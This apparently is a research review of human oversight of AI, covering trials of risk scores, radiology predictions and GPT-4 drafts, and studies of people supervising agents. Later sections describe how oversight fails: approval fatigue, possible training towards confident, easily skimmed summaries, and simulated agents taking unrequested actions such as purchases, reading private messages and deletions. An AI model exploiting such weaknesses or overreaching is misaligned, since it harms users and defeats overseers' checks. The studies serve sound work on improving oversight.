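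The contested case is AI that checks other AI. In the model, the cost of this checking falls with computing power, just as the cost of doing the work does. The pessimistic conclusion comes from an added penalty for shared mistakes, since a checker built like the agent may overlook the same things. Catalini and colleagues assume that this penalty is much greater than 1 but do not estimate it, although the value of AI checking depends heavily on its size. If an agent makes 100 bad payments and an AI checker overlooks one in ten, 10 remain. If the checker shares the agent's weaknesses and overlooks six in ten, 60 remain. That is still better than no check, but much worse than keeping a clerk who would have missed 30, whom the factory might have removed because it expected the checker to miss only 10. The factory could measure how often the checker overlooks the agent's mistakes by running it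 on payments already known to be wrong.

Slow feedback limits human and AI checkers alike, because neither can inspect a result that has not happened yet. A person reviewing a five-year forecast is guessing too, though she may guess better. Earlier evidence, such as a supplier's quarterly accounts, helps both. The assumption that verification will stay human therefore seems wrong for tasks with a quick and definite test. It is more plausible where people recognise what they wanted only when they see it, or where an agent and its AI checker are likely to make the same mistakes. Nobody has yet shown how much of the work that firms give to agents falls into these two categories.

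### What someone would have to measure

Each model suits some systems better than others, and each needs figures that theory cannot supply.

| Model | Fits best | What someone has to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Autor and colleagues | Traditional software | Which parts of a job people can state as rules |
| Agrawal and colleagues | Predictive models | How much a person's judgment adds to a prediction, and how fast it gets worse as she watches more cases |
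| Athey and colleagues | Predictive models that recommend an action or report that they are unsure | How effort changes with authority and with the system's reliability |
| Demirer and colleagues | Generative AI working through several steps, and agents whose steps people can undo | Success rates for each step, and the share of errors that a final check catches |
| Catalini and colleagues | Agents | What a check costs, and how often agent and checker make the same mistake |

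The restrictions in the middle column may not hold for chatbots and agents. In the basic authority model, the AI either finds the right answer or reports nothing, so the person knows when to step in. A chatbot usually gives an answer whether or not it has found the right one. In the chaining model, the only loss from a failed attempt is the time spent checking it. This is reasonable for a draft report, but an agent that takes four attempts to settle an invoice may have emailed the supplier four times or paid twice.

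Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, warn against applying models of human workers to AI agents unchanged. They compare an agent's goal to an incomplete contract, which cannot cover every situation. Developers train an agent to pursue an objective but cannot be sure which objective it has learned. They think there is too little evidence on how agents behave, and findings about one generation may not hold for the next. A value of α or β measured for one agent might be out of date after the supplier's next update.

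Small errors in such figures can change who should decide. In the case with 60% reliability, the person should decide because her effort drops to 0.4 when the AI decides. If it dropped only to 0.45, letting the AI decide would yield 74.4 instead of 72.8 and would be the better choice. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) provides some evidence that effort does respond to AI. In its fact-checking experiment, people tried less hard when they saw a confident AI prediction, and the best policy let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and gave people the rest.

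## Experiments with predictions and generated drafts

Some of these missing figures, such as how much a person adds to a prediction, can come from experiments that randomly assign who gets a system's help. To find out whether a person and a system should work together, a study has to compare the results of the person alone, the system alone, and the two together. Suppose a clerk catches 60 of 100 frauds alone, a fraud model catches 80 alone, and the clerk catches 70 when she sees the model's scores. The clerk does better with the model, but the model alone catches ten more frauds than the two together. A study that didn't test the model alone would report only the clerk's improvement.

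In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) stress that the result of one of these comparisons does not settle the others. A tool that predicts better than judges may still not improve their decisions, because they may ignore it or follow it in the wrong cases.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses came in decision tasks, where people choose among given options. Creation tasks, such as writing a text, showed an average gain of 0.19, but they made up only about a tenth of the results, and the gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Combining the two tended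 to help when people outperformed the AI and to hurt when the AI outperformed people. Most of these experiments predate the wide use of chatbots, so the averages describe earlier systems.

### A risk score for judges

When police in Dane County, Wisconsin, arrest someone, a judge soon decides whether the person can sign a promise to return to court (a signature bond) or must deposit money to be released (cash bail). The Public Safety Assessment is a predictive model that scores the risk that the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. It uses nine factors, mainly criminal history and age. A set of rules then turns the scores into a recommendation, which the judge may ignore.

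In the trial described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), a court employee numbered cases in order of arrival. The judge received a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the criminal history behind them only for even-numbered cases. In all cases, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and sometimes heard from the defence about the defendant's job and family.

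Judging which decisions were right is harder. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) evaluate each decision by what the arrested person would do if released on a signature bond. They count the bond as correct if the person would commit no new crime, and cash bail as correct otherwise. But nobody can observe how a person given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and it affects any system whose decisions determine which outcomes people can observe. For example, the factory may never learn whether an invoice it refused to pay was genuine.

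Random assignment gets around part of the problem. The early counts from Imai and colleagues, converted to cases per 1,000, show how.

| Decision and outcome | Judge alone | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, no new crime | 524 | 531 |
| Signature bond, new crime | 224 | 213 |
| Cash bail | 252 | 256 |

Let *H* be the number of people in every 1,000 who would commit no new crime on a signature bond. *H* is unknown, but it should be about the same in both groups because they were formed at random. The judge alone gave unnecessary bail to *H* − 524 people, and the judge with the score gave it to *H* − 531. That is seven fewer unnecessary bail decisions with the score, whatever the value of *H*. The table also shows 11 fewer signature bonds for people who went on to commit a crime.

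The combined reduction is less than two errors per 100 cases. With 1,891 cases, the margin of error on this simple comparison is about seven per 100 in either direction, so chance could easily explain the difference. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no significant improvement, using slightly updated data and a method that adjusts for differences between cases. They call their estimates relatively precise, but the simple comparison could not rule out a moderate benefit or harm.

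The judge took some notice of the score. Decisions matched the recommendation in 76% of cases when the judge had seen it and 70% when the judge had not. The same judge handled both groups and might have learned from the printouts how to assess cases without one, which would make the groups more alike. To reduce this risk, the analysis used only each person's first case, and earlier checks found no sign that one case's printout affected the next decision.

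The recommendation did not decide by itself in any group, so the results of using it alone have to be calculated. When the judge imposed cash bail against the recommendation, the outcome on a signature bond is unknown. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculated the best and worst results consistent with the data. Even with this uncertainty, the recommendation alone would have led to clearly more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's decisions. Whether that makes it worse overall depends on how bad each of the two errors is considered, as with the factory's fraud threshold. For new crimes, the judge's decisions are better if unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a mistaken signature bond. For new violent crimes, a ratio of 0.35 is enough, according to the preprint by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024). Below these ratios the data are inconclusive, and they do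 not show the recommendation to be better at any ratio between 0.01 and 100.

They also gave the score's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model, and asked it to choose between bail and release. Its choices also included more unnecessary bail than the judge's. Llama 3 is an older model, and it received only a short list of facts, without the police officer's account that the judge had read.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results, which cover more cases. Seeing the score moved judges' decisions modestly towards its recommendations. Among people with a new-crime score of 5 out of 6, 45% received signature bonds when the judge saw the score and 58% when the judge did not. But 28% of cases with the score led to a new crime, compared with 27% without it, a difference that chance can explain.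 Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The score separated high-risk from low-risk people poorly, and cash bail seems to have changed few people's behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of those arrested would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail. If that is right, even a perfect score could have prevented few crimes. The estimate also shows a weakness in the definition of a correct decision, which counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would commit a crime on a signature bond, even if they would commit the same crime after paying. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that a fuller definition would compare behaviour under both decisions, but it would need stronger assumptions.

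The trial tested one score in one county, and a better predictor might have a larger effect. Measuring how often judges override such scores in ordinary practice requires field studies.

### How radiologists weigh a probability

In a radiology experiment, the predictive model was more accurate than most of the radiologists it advised. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. Along with each X-ray, the radiologists saw the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither, depending on the randomly assigned condition. The AI was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and had no access to the clinical history.

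For each possible condition, the radiologists gave a probability and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. Many conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists. The results therefore show how closely the radiologists agreed with the specialists, who may have been wrong.

The researchers compared each radiologist's own readings across conditions, because radiologists vary so widely in skill that comparing different doctors would have required a very large group. They used three designs. Most participants read 60 patient cases once each, 15 in each of the four conditions. A second group read every case in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the AI's earlier answer. A third group read 50 cases without the AI and then again with it. The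 three designs gave similar results.

On its own, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Given a randomly chosen X-ray with the condition and another without it, the AI gave the higher probability to the one with the condition 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Combining its prediction with a radiologist's in the best way raised this to 88%, so the radiologists knew something that the AI did not. Seeing the clinical history also reduced the radiologists' errors by 4%.

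Seeing the AI's prediction did not reduce the radiologists' errors on average. Their probability estimates moved 18% closer to the AI's, so they had not ignored it. They also took about 4% longer, which suggests that they had not stopped trying. The average combined opposite effects. The prediction helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and when the radiologist was unsure. It did harm when the AI was unsure and when the radiologist was already confident that the condition was absent.

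To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight the radiologists gave to each source. Their preferred model uses odds, which are the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent. Leaving out random variation, it is

log(reported odds) = 0.26 × log(AI evidence) + 0.88 × log(doctor's own odds).

"AI evidence" is how many times more likely the AI's prediction is for a patient with the condition than for one without it. If the AI and the doctor had independent information, both weights should be 1. Say a doctor puts the probability at 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4, and the AI evidence is 4. With weights of 1, the odds become 1 to 1 and the probability rises to 50%. With the estimated weights, the probability rises only to about 30%. The researchers call this automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias.

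Giving a good prediction too little weight would waste some of its value but would not make decisions worse than they would be without it. The harm comes from a second mistake, which is that the doctors treated the AI's information as separate from their own, even though the two overlap because both draw on the same X-ray. If the doctor's 20% and the AI's prediction both rest on the same faint shadow, the prediction may add nothing new, in which case she should stay at 20%.

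She may even need to lower her estimate when the AI's prediction is above the average risk. Suppose 15% of all patients have the condition and the AI gives this one 30%. If the AI usually gives 60% for X-rays that look as suspicious as this one, a prediction of 30% is a reason to think the condition less likely. In the experiment, doctors raised their probabilities when the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, although a correct calculation would on average have lowered them.

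The researchers then asked who should decide each case, given that a doctor's time costs far more than an AI prediction. For most cases, it was best to let either the AI or the doctor decide alone. Showing the doctor the prediction was seldom best, although it would be best far more often if doctors combined the information correctly. As with the factory's fraud threshold, someone has to choose in advance which decisions never reach a person. Here that choice can divide the work on a single X-ray, with the AI ruling out one condition and a doctor assessing another.

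It is too early to apply this split everywhere. The doctors had only a short introduction with 50 example patients, and although about 48% already improved with the prediction, some would probably learn to use it better with practice. The AI dates from 2019 and showed only probabilities, so the best split for a newer system may be different. Other forms of assistance have worked better. Knowable Magazine reports an analysis of 43 trials that found doctors using AI discover more polyps during colonoscopies. A likely reason is that a doctor can look again at a spot the AI has marked, whereas a probability gives her nothing new to look at. Finding more polyps does not by itself show that patients live longer.

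### Drafts from a generative model

With generative AI, the person often starts from an answer that already looks finished. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) tested this by randomly assigning 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

About half of the consultants did 18 tasks involved in developing a new shoe for a manufacturer, including suggesting ideas, describing the market and writing a persuasive memo. The researchers expected GPT-4 to do these well. Consultants with the AI completed 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced answers that graders rated about 40% higher. Those who had scored below average in an earlier test gained the most. Consultants with the AI also produced ideas that were more alike, which matters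 to a company that asks several people in order to get different suggestions.

The other consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in. The spreadsheet suggested one answer, but details in interviews with staff changed it, and the researchers had designed the case so that GPT-4 would probably miss those details. About 84% of consultants without AI found the right answer, and the share was 19 percentage points lower on average among those with AI. Graders still rated the AI users' written recommendations more highly, even when the conclusion was wrong.

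The 19-point fall shows what can happen when people rely on a convincing wrong answer, but not how often it happens at work, since the researchers looked for a task that would cause it. Newer models would probably solve this case, but consultants using them would still have to recognise the tasks they get wrong, which is hard because a model can succeed at one task and fail at a similar one. The trial mainly compared consultants with and without AI, so it does not establish how much the consultants added to what GPT-4 would have written alone.

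### Weighing a score and judging a draft

A person who receives a score has to make one adjustment to their own opinion. The clerk who sees a 3% fraud probability still has to look at the invoice and decide what it means. Her likely mistakes are giving the score the wrong weight and counting the same warning sign twice. The factory can measure both by comparing her decisions with and without scores on invoices with known outcomes.

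If a generative model drafts an assessment arguing that the same invoice is genuine, she may never form her own opinion. She can check each sentence, find no mistake, and still miss a fact the draft leaves out, such as the new bank account. To notice the omission, she has to know what a good assessment would contain, and polished writing doesn't help her with that. The consultants faced this problem with the brands, because a recommendation based only on the spreadsheet was clear and well argued.

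This suggests handling scores and drafts differently. With a score, the factory can decide which invoices the clerk should see and whether to show her the number. Before she opens a draft, it can ask her to write down her own conclusion, or at least the two or three most important facts. That takes some of the time the draft was meant to save, so it makes sense mainly where an omission would be expensive. None of these trials tested this with drafts, and the radiologists who read the X-rays before seeing the AI's prediction still did not combine it well with their own opinion.

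The difference may also help explain the gains in creation tasks in the meta-analysis. A writer can keep the good parts of a draft and replace the rest, whereas someone choosing between bail and release has to take one or the other. But many drafts contain a decision. The consultants had to choose a brand and write up their recommendation, and the AI improved the writing but made the choice worse.

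### Stronger models in decision tasks

Later trials with language models have made the older averages harder to interpret. Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose, with or without GPT-4. Doctors who could use it scored 76%, and those with the usual reference sources scored 74%, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Like the radiologists, the doctors gained little from assistance, even though GPT-4 was a better aid than the one the radiologists had.

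A second trial by many of the same researchers, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), asked 92 doctors what to do next for a patient, such as whether to start a treatment. This time the doctors with GPT-4 scored about 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it, though they took longer. They scored about the same as GPT-4 alone.

A language model can therefore improve people's decisions, but doctors with GPT-4 did not do better than GPT-4 alone in either trial. As models improve, the model alone becomes harder to beat, and an improvement over the unaided person is weaker evidence of whether the person is needed. Written cases also favour the model, because someone has already chosen and recorded the relevant facts. A doctor with a real patient has to find those facts, and the radiologists' gain from clinical history suggests that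 such information is useful. Developers have since replaced GPT-4 with much stronger models, so its scores are a poor guide to how current models would perform.

### Learning while the AI writes the code

People can judge a draft only if they know the subject, and using drafts may affect how well they learn it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with a Python library new to them. A randomly selected group could use an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz without AI.

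The programmers who had used the assistant scored 50% on average, and the others scored 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill that someone checking an AI's code needs most. The assistant's users finished about two minutes sooner on average, but the difference was not statistically significant, partly because some of them spent a long time writing questions.

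How programmers used the AI assistant seems to have mattered. Those who had it write everything tended to finish quickly but score badly. Those who asked it to explain the ideas, or asked follow-up questions about code it had written, tended to score much better. The programmers chose how to use the assistant rather than being randomly assigned, so the more curious ones might have learned more in any case. The groups were also small.

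The study gives some support to the economic models' assumption that people who delegate their work become worse at checking it. But it measured learning of one unfamiliar library on a single day, so it cannot show whether experienced programmers lose skills they already have. A programmer who needs the library once may reasonably choose not to learn it. An employer that expects her to approve AI-written code for the next five years has more reason to care, and could set aside some tasks for her to do without the assistant.

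### What changes after the trial ends

Most of these experiments observed people for hours or, at most, a few months, which may be too short for them to learn when a system deserves trust. The radiologists were not told as they worked whether following the AI had been right, but a hospital could give them that feedback for years. Reliance could also grow over time if people who see hundreds of good drafts stop reading them carefully. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call for longer studies of judges for this reason, although they find no evidence so far that judges rely on risk scores too much. The Dane County trial assigned cases for about two and a half years, but its published comparisons average over that period, so they do not show how a judge's use of the score changed.

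A trial also keeps the job fixed. The consultants' tasks and the radiologists' X-rays did not depend on what the AI could do. Outside a trial, an employer that sees work getting done 25% faster may give each person more of it, leaving less time to check each draft. It may also hire fewer beginners, or hand a whole series of steps to an agent. Trials of single drafts do not cover how people would supervise that agent.

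It is also difficult to measure in experiments how often people catch rare errors. If one draft in 500 contains a serious mistake, a consultant who completes 18 tasks has less than a 4% chance of seeing one. A trial with several hundred consultants would produce only a handful of such drafts, too few to show how often people catch them. An office that handles 10,000 drafts a month would receive about 20.

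## Experiments in which people instruct or supervise agents

Catching rare errors is also the main job of anyone who supervises a reliable agent, but the agent's reliability may leave them badly prepared for it. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation leaves people the hardest interventions while taking away the practice they need. An operator who rarely runs a plant by hand has to take over when something unusual goes wrong, with rusty skills and a poor understanding of what the machinery was just doing.

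Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this argument to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that people need to watch agents at work because nobody can list in advance every series of steps an agent might take, and a finished result can hide a bad step. The user therefore has to pursue her own goal while approving the agent's requests and following its plans, searches and messages, which arrive faster than she can examine them. After enough requests, she starts to approve out of habit, which researchers call approval fatigue. Over a longer period, they argue, she also loses skill at the work itself because the agent now does it.

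Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers may treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well, and train later versions on it. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour agents that write confident, easily skimmed summaries, and users will then check even less. They present this as a risk and have no data from a developer showing that it has happened.

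Their slogan combines two effects, fatigue and loss of skill, which develop at different speeds. Fatigue can set in within an hour, and a break may cure it. Loss of skill takes months or years and comes from not doing the work, so even a clerk who handed over her payments and never checked them again would lose the skill. Experiments with agents have mostly lasted about an hour, which is long enough to study attention but not loss of skill. The better evidence on loss of skill comes from doctors at work.

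Better tools could reduce how much a supervisor has to check, for example by summarizing what matters or sending her only the doubtful steps. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with this approach, but they do not expect tools to be enough, since people seldom read explanations closely, explanations can be wrong, and a better interface does not relieve the fatigue of a long session. They suggest that an agent should finish a sensible unit of work before asking for review, that software should check whatever needs no judgment, and that people should record their own view before seeing the agent's. They also want employers to rotate staff, have them do some work without AI, and plant known errors to see who notices.

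Planted errors would suit the factory's accounts department. If the finance manager slips ten false invoices into a month's payments and the clerk stops four, the manager can roughly estimate what share of real frauds the clerk would stop. She could not estimate that from the number of payments the clerk approved. Mitchell and colleagues have not tested their remedies together, but other researchers have tested some of the ideas on both sides.

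### Writing instructions for an agent

In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra had each participant write instructions for two AI agents, one to buy a used car and one to sell it. Participants could test their instructions in simulated negotiations as often as they liked, and their agents then bargained with other participants' agents. The seller could trade the car in elsewhere for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so a deal between them left $4,000 to divide. If two agents failed to agree, neither side gained anything. A comparison group bargained over the same car themselves. Ellmo, an AI company that has summarised the experiment, reports that 299 people used agents and 304 did not.

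Everyone had the same goal, to get as much of the $4,000 as possible, but the results depended on who had written the instructions as well as on the randomness in what a language model writes. They were at least as spread out as when people bargained themselves. Personal characteristics explained about 17% of the variation, even though the agents were given no information about the people instructing them. Embeddings of the instructions, which represent text as lists of numbers, explained 63%, so a good deal seems to have depended on what people wrote. Gender and personality sometimes had the opposite effect to that in direct bargaining, which suggests that a good negotiator does not necessarily write good instructions for an agent.

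Imas and colleagues define "machine fluency" as the ability to instruct an agent so that it pursues one's own objective. This largely means making planning decisions in advance. The person writing the instructions decides how to open, when to concede and when to walk away in negotiations they will not see, while the agent decides on each offer. People who are good at this would get better prices with the same agent, so machine fluency could become a new source of inequality.

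Instructions can also fail when the agent follows them exactly. Suppose a buyer wants to gain as much as possible on average, but tells her agent to accept no less than $3,000 of the $4,000. An even split would give her $2,000, so her instruction does better only if more than two-thirds of the negotiations end in a deal. If the sellers give their agents similar instructions, there may be no deals at all.

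Imas and colleagues use the term "specification hazard" for the risk that arises when instructions are incomplete and nobody can see exactly what the agent is trying to achieve. A commission gives a human negotiator a reason to act in the employer's interest where the instructions leave gaps, but it does not motivate an AI agent.

The experiment was simpler than most real purchases. Participants negotiated only over price, and their bonus was their average gain divided by 1,000, so an even split paid $2. They could also practise before their instructions counted, which people usually can't do before sending an agent to a real supplier. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes a larger contest in which people wrote and refined prompts for negotiating agents. Across more than 180,000 negotiations, warmth was associated with better outcomes, so the tone people ask an agent to use may matter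 as well as the limits they set.

Better models made little difference in the car experiment, but they got better prices in Anthropic's *Project Deal*, in which 69 employees had agents trade their real belongings, each with a budget of $100. Practical Ecommerce reports that agents using Anthropic's stronger Opus model earned $2.68 more per sale than those using the smaller Haiku, and paid $2.45 less per purchase. The two findings may be compatible, because in *Project Deal* Claude interviewed each employee and the answers shaped the agent's instructions, so less depended on how well the employee could write a prompt. An interview could also reduce specification hazard if it covers things the person would not have thought to mention.

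### Finding errors in finished work

After an agent finishes, its supervisor may have only its answer and a record of what it did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a better display of that record helps people find errors. It reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The agent, Magentic-UI, can browse the web, run code and handle files, and it shows its plan, a description of each action and screenshots.

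In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got to the right answer. Participants found the record long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final result.

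The second study compared three ways of summarising the record: a flowchart of the steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, people recognised this 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the checklist. Each summary was used with different tasks, which may explain part of the gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because a sensible series of steps can still include a wrong number.

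For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the checklist into a new interface, with links from each item to the relevant part of the record. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% |
| Average confidence (1 to 7) | 4.17 | 4.60 |
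| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |

With the new display, people judged 37 of 48 answers correctly instead of 35. The averages for each kind of answer imply that they rejected 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the new display did not help them catch more errors. The two additional correct judgments came from accepting more right answers. With so few participants, all these differences are uncertain. The clearest is the rise in confidence among people who accepted wrong answers, and even there the range of plausible values almost includes zero.

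The way the researchers made the checklist may explain the higher confidence. They wrote it by hand, following the agent's own account without checking that account against anything else. This made the account easier to read, but any requirement the agent had wrongly recorded as met still got a green tick.

The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o in the second study and GPT-5 in the third. Current agents would probably get more of these tasks right, so their supervisors would have less reason to be suspicious than people who know they are in a test and find that half the answers are wrong.

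Programmers can run the code an agent writes, which gives them evidence that does not come from the agent. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks and an agent that wrote the code. The code was correct in two tasks. In another two, it had a defect that made the supplied checks fail, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the other two, it had a silent defect that the checks did not catch. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read and change the code, run their own examples and question the agent before submitting their work.

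Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far people got with visible failures and with silent defects. People readily noticed the visible failures but fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects that had a result.

| What the participant did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked more, but only in a general way | 23 |
| Tested a particular risk, but not one that would reveal the defect | 5 |
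| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should then be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not reveal it. To think of the refund test, a participant had to consider how this particular program might be wrong.

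Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had found the defect. In 34 of the 43 cases where it remained, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Neither the amount of typing and mouse movement nor heart measurements distinguished the people who fixed defects from those who missed them, and eye movements did not do so reliably. The people who fixed defects took longer, 10.8 minutes on average against 5.8, and spent more of that time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. An employer that counted clicks and keystrokes to check whether staff were supervising properly would miss this difference. People's ratings of their own thoroughness were somewhat more useful, but only when compared with the ratings they usually gave themselves.

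Python beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed. They fixed 51% of silent defects in the second round, up from 28% in the first. About 91% checked beyond the minimum in both rounds, but more of them recognised the defect in the second. Some had realised that the tasks contained traps, which a real agent's user would not know. A visible failure may also have briefly made people more careful. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the evidence is weak.

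The tasks were short, nothing depended on the code, and at least one participant said they would have checked more if the stakes had been higher. People fixed defects between 8% and 75% of the time, depending on the task, so the overall figure of 39% mostly reflects which defects the researchers chose. The age of the model matters less because the researchers planted the defects, although newer agents may make different kinds of errors.

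### Approving or stopping actions

Reviewing an agent's work after it finishes is too late to stop it from sending a message or spending money. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways of controlling an agent's actions before they happen. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Of the 18 actions the agent tried to take, 11 were necessary for what the user had asked. The other seven went beyond the request, and included buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading private messages and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

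One group approved or refused every action. For the second group, a language model had decided in advance which actions could go ahead and which needed the person's approval. The third group wrote standing rules before the day began. They chose whether the agent could always act, had to ask, or could never act in each of four areas: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

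| | Approve each action | Automatic routing | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Approval requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Unrequested actions approved when the agent asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. After adjustment for the order and type of action, their blocking rate was 20 percentage points lower than that of people who approved each action, with a margin of error of 12 points. The adjusted gap with the automatic routing group was 14.5 points, but it was not statistically reliable after correction for the number of comparisons. Yan assigned people to the groups at random at first, then put all new recruits in the group with rules.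 Among the 94 people assigned at random, the gaps were 25 and 19 points, so the later recruits do not explain the result.

Most of the rules left the decision for later, with participants choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "always" for 10. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, people approved 133 when the agent asked. Counting all unrequested actions, including those the rules decided, 60% went ahead in this group, compared with 40% in the group that approved each action. The higher rate therefore can't be explained by the approval figures leaving out people who chose "never", which could make the approval rate look high because the remaining people were more permissive. Yan's experiment can't show why the rate was higher, but writing rules may have made people feel that they had already made the important decisions.

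The automatic routing is a good test of selective checking because the model sorted the actions very well. It let eight necessary actions through and referred the other ten to the person, including all seven that went beyond the request. People had fewer actions to review and should have refused most of them, yet they still approved 46% of the unrequested ones.

Some of the approvals may not have been mistakes. An action counted as unrequested if the task did not call for it, but a traveller might still want the $12 insurance that the agent offered to add, and no real money or messages were involved. But participants had also answered questions about similar actions before the simulated day began, and those in the group with rules later approved 24 of 56 unrequested actions of a kind they had said an assistant should never take. One simulated day can't show how people treat an agent they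 use every week. Usage records are a better source for that.

Web pages can also be designed to mislead their users. Designers call these tricks dark patterns, and examples include a pre-ticked box for sharing personal data and a false claim that an offer is about to end. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, built 16 websites with one dark pattern each. Twenty-two people used half of the sites themselves. For the other half, they supervised recordings of Operator, an OpenAI agent that works in a web browser. They could pause the recording, let it continue, which counted as approval, or skip the rest, which counted as disagreement. They could not correct an individual step and then let Operator carry on, as they might with a live agent.

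Supervised agents avoided the trick more often than people alone on ten of the sites, equally often on four and less often on two. For example, supervised agents avoided the ticked box 80% of the time, compared with 33% for people alone. About 11 people faced each site in each condition, so one person could shift a result by about nine percentage points. Participants often protected themselves without recognising the trick because they stopped when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them.

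It is less clear how much the people contributed. When Tang and colleagues first tested the agents without human supervision, Operator avoided 11 of the 16 tricks. On the other five sites, it stopped and asked the user what to do. With a person supervising, the avoidance rate was above 90% on the 11 sites that Operator had handled alone, but only between 25% and 82% on the five where it had asked. Users may feel protected when an agent stops to ask, but the protection depends on how they answer, and Yan's participants also approved many actions when the agent asked.

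Supervising also narrowed what people looked at. Several looked only at the product the agent had chosen, or the one tab it had opened, and missed what was on the rest of the site. Participants reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of cases when supervising and 59% when working alone. The difference is small but fits Bainbridge's concern that people who are not doing the work know less about the situation when they have to step in. Operator dates from 2025, and newer agents may spot more of these tricks, but website designers can also adapt them to agents.

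### Failures of attention and missing evidence

The four supervision studies gave people different jobs, and different things would have revealed the problem.

| Study | What the person had to do | What would have revealed the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | Judge a finished answer from the agent's record | The original web page, or a fact the agent never found |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Accept or repair finished code | A test of the requirement that the code broke |
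| Yan | Allow or refuse an action | A comparison of the request with the original task |
| Tang and colleagues | Watch the agent and stop it in time | A detail on the page, sometimes away from where the agent was looking |

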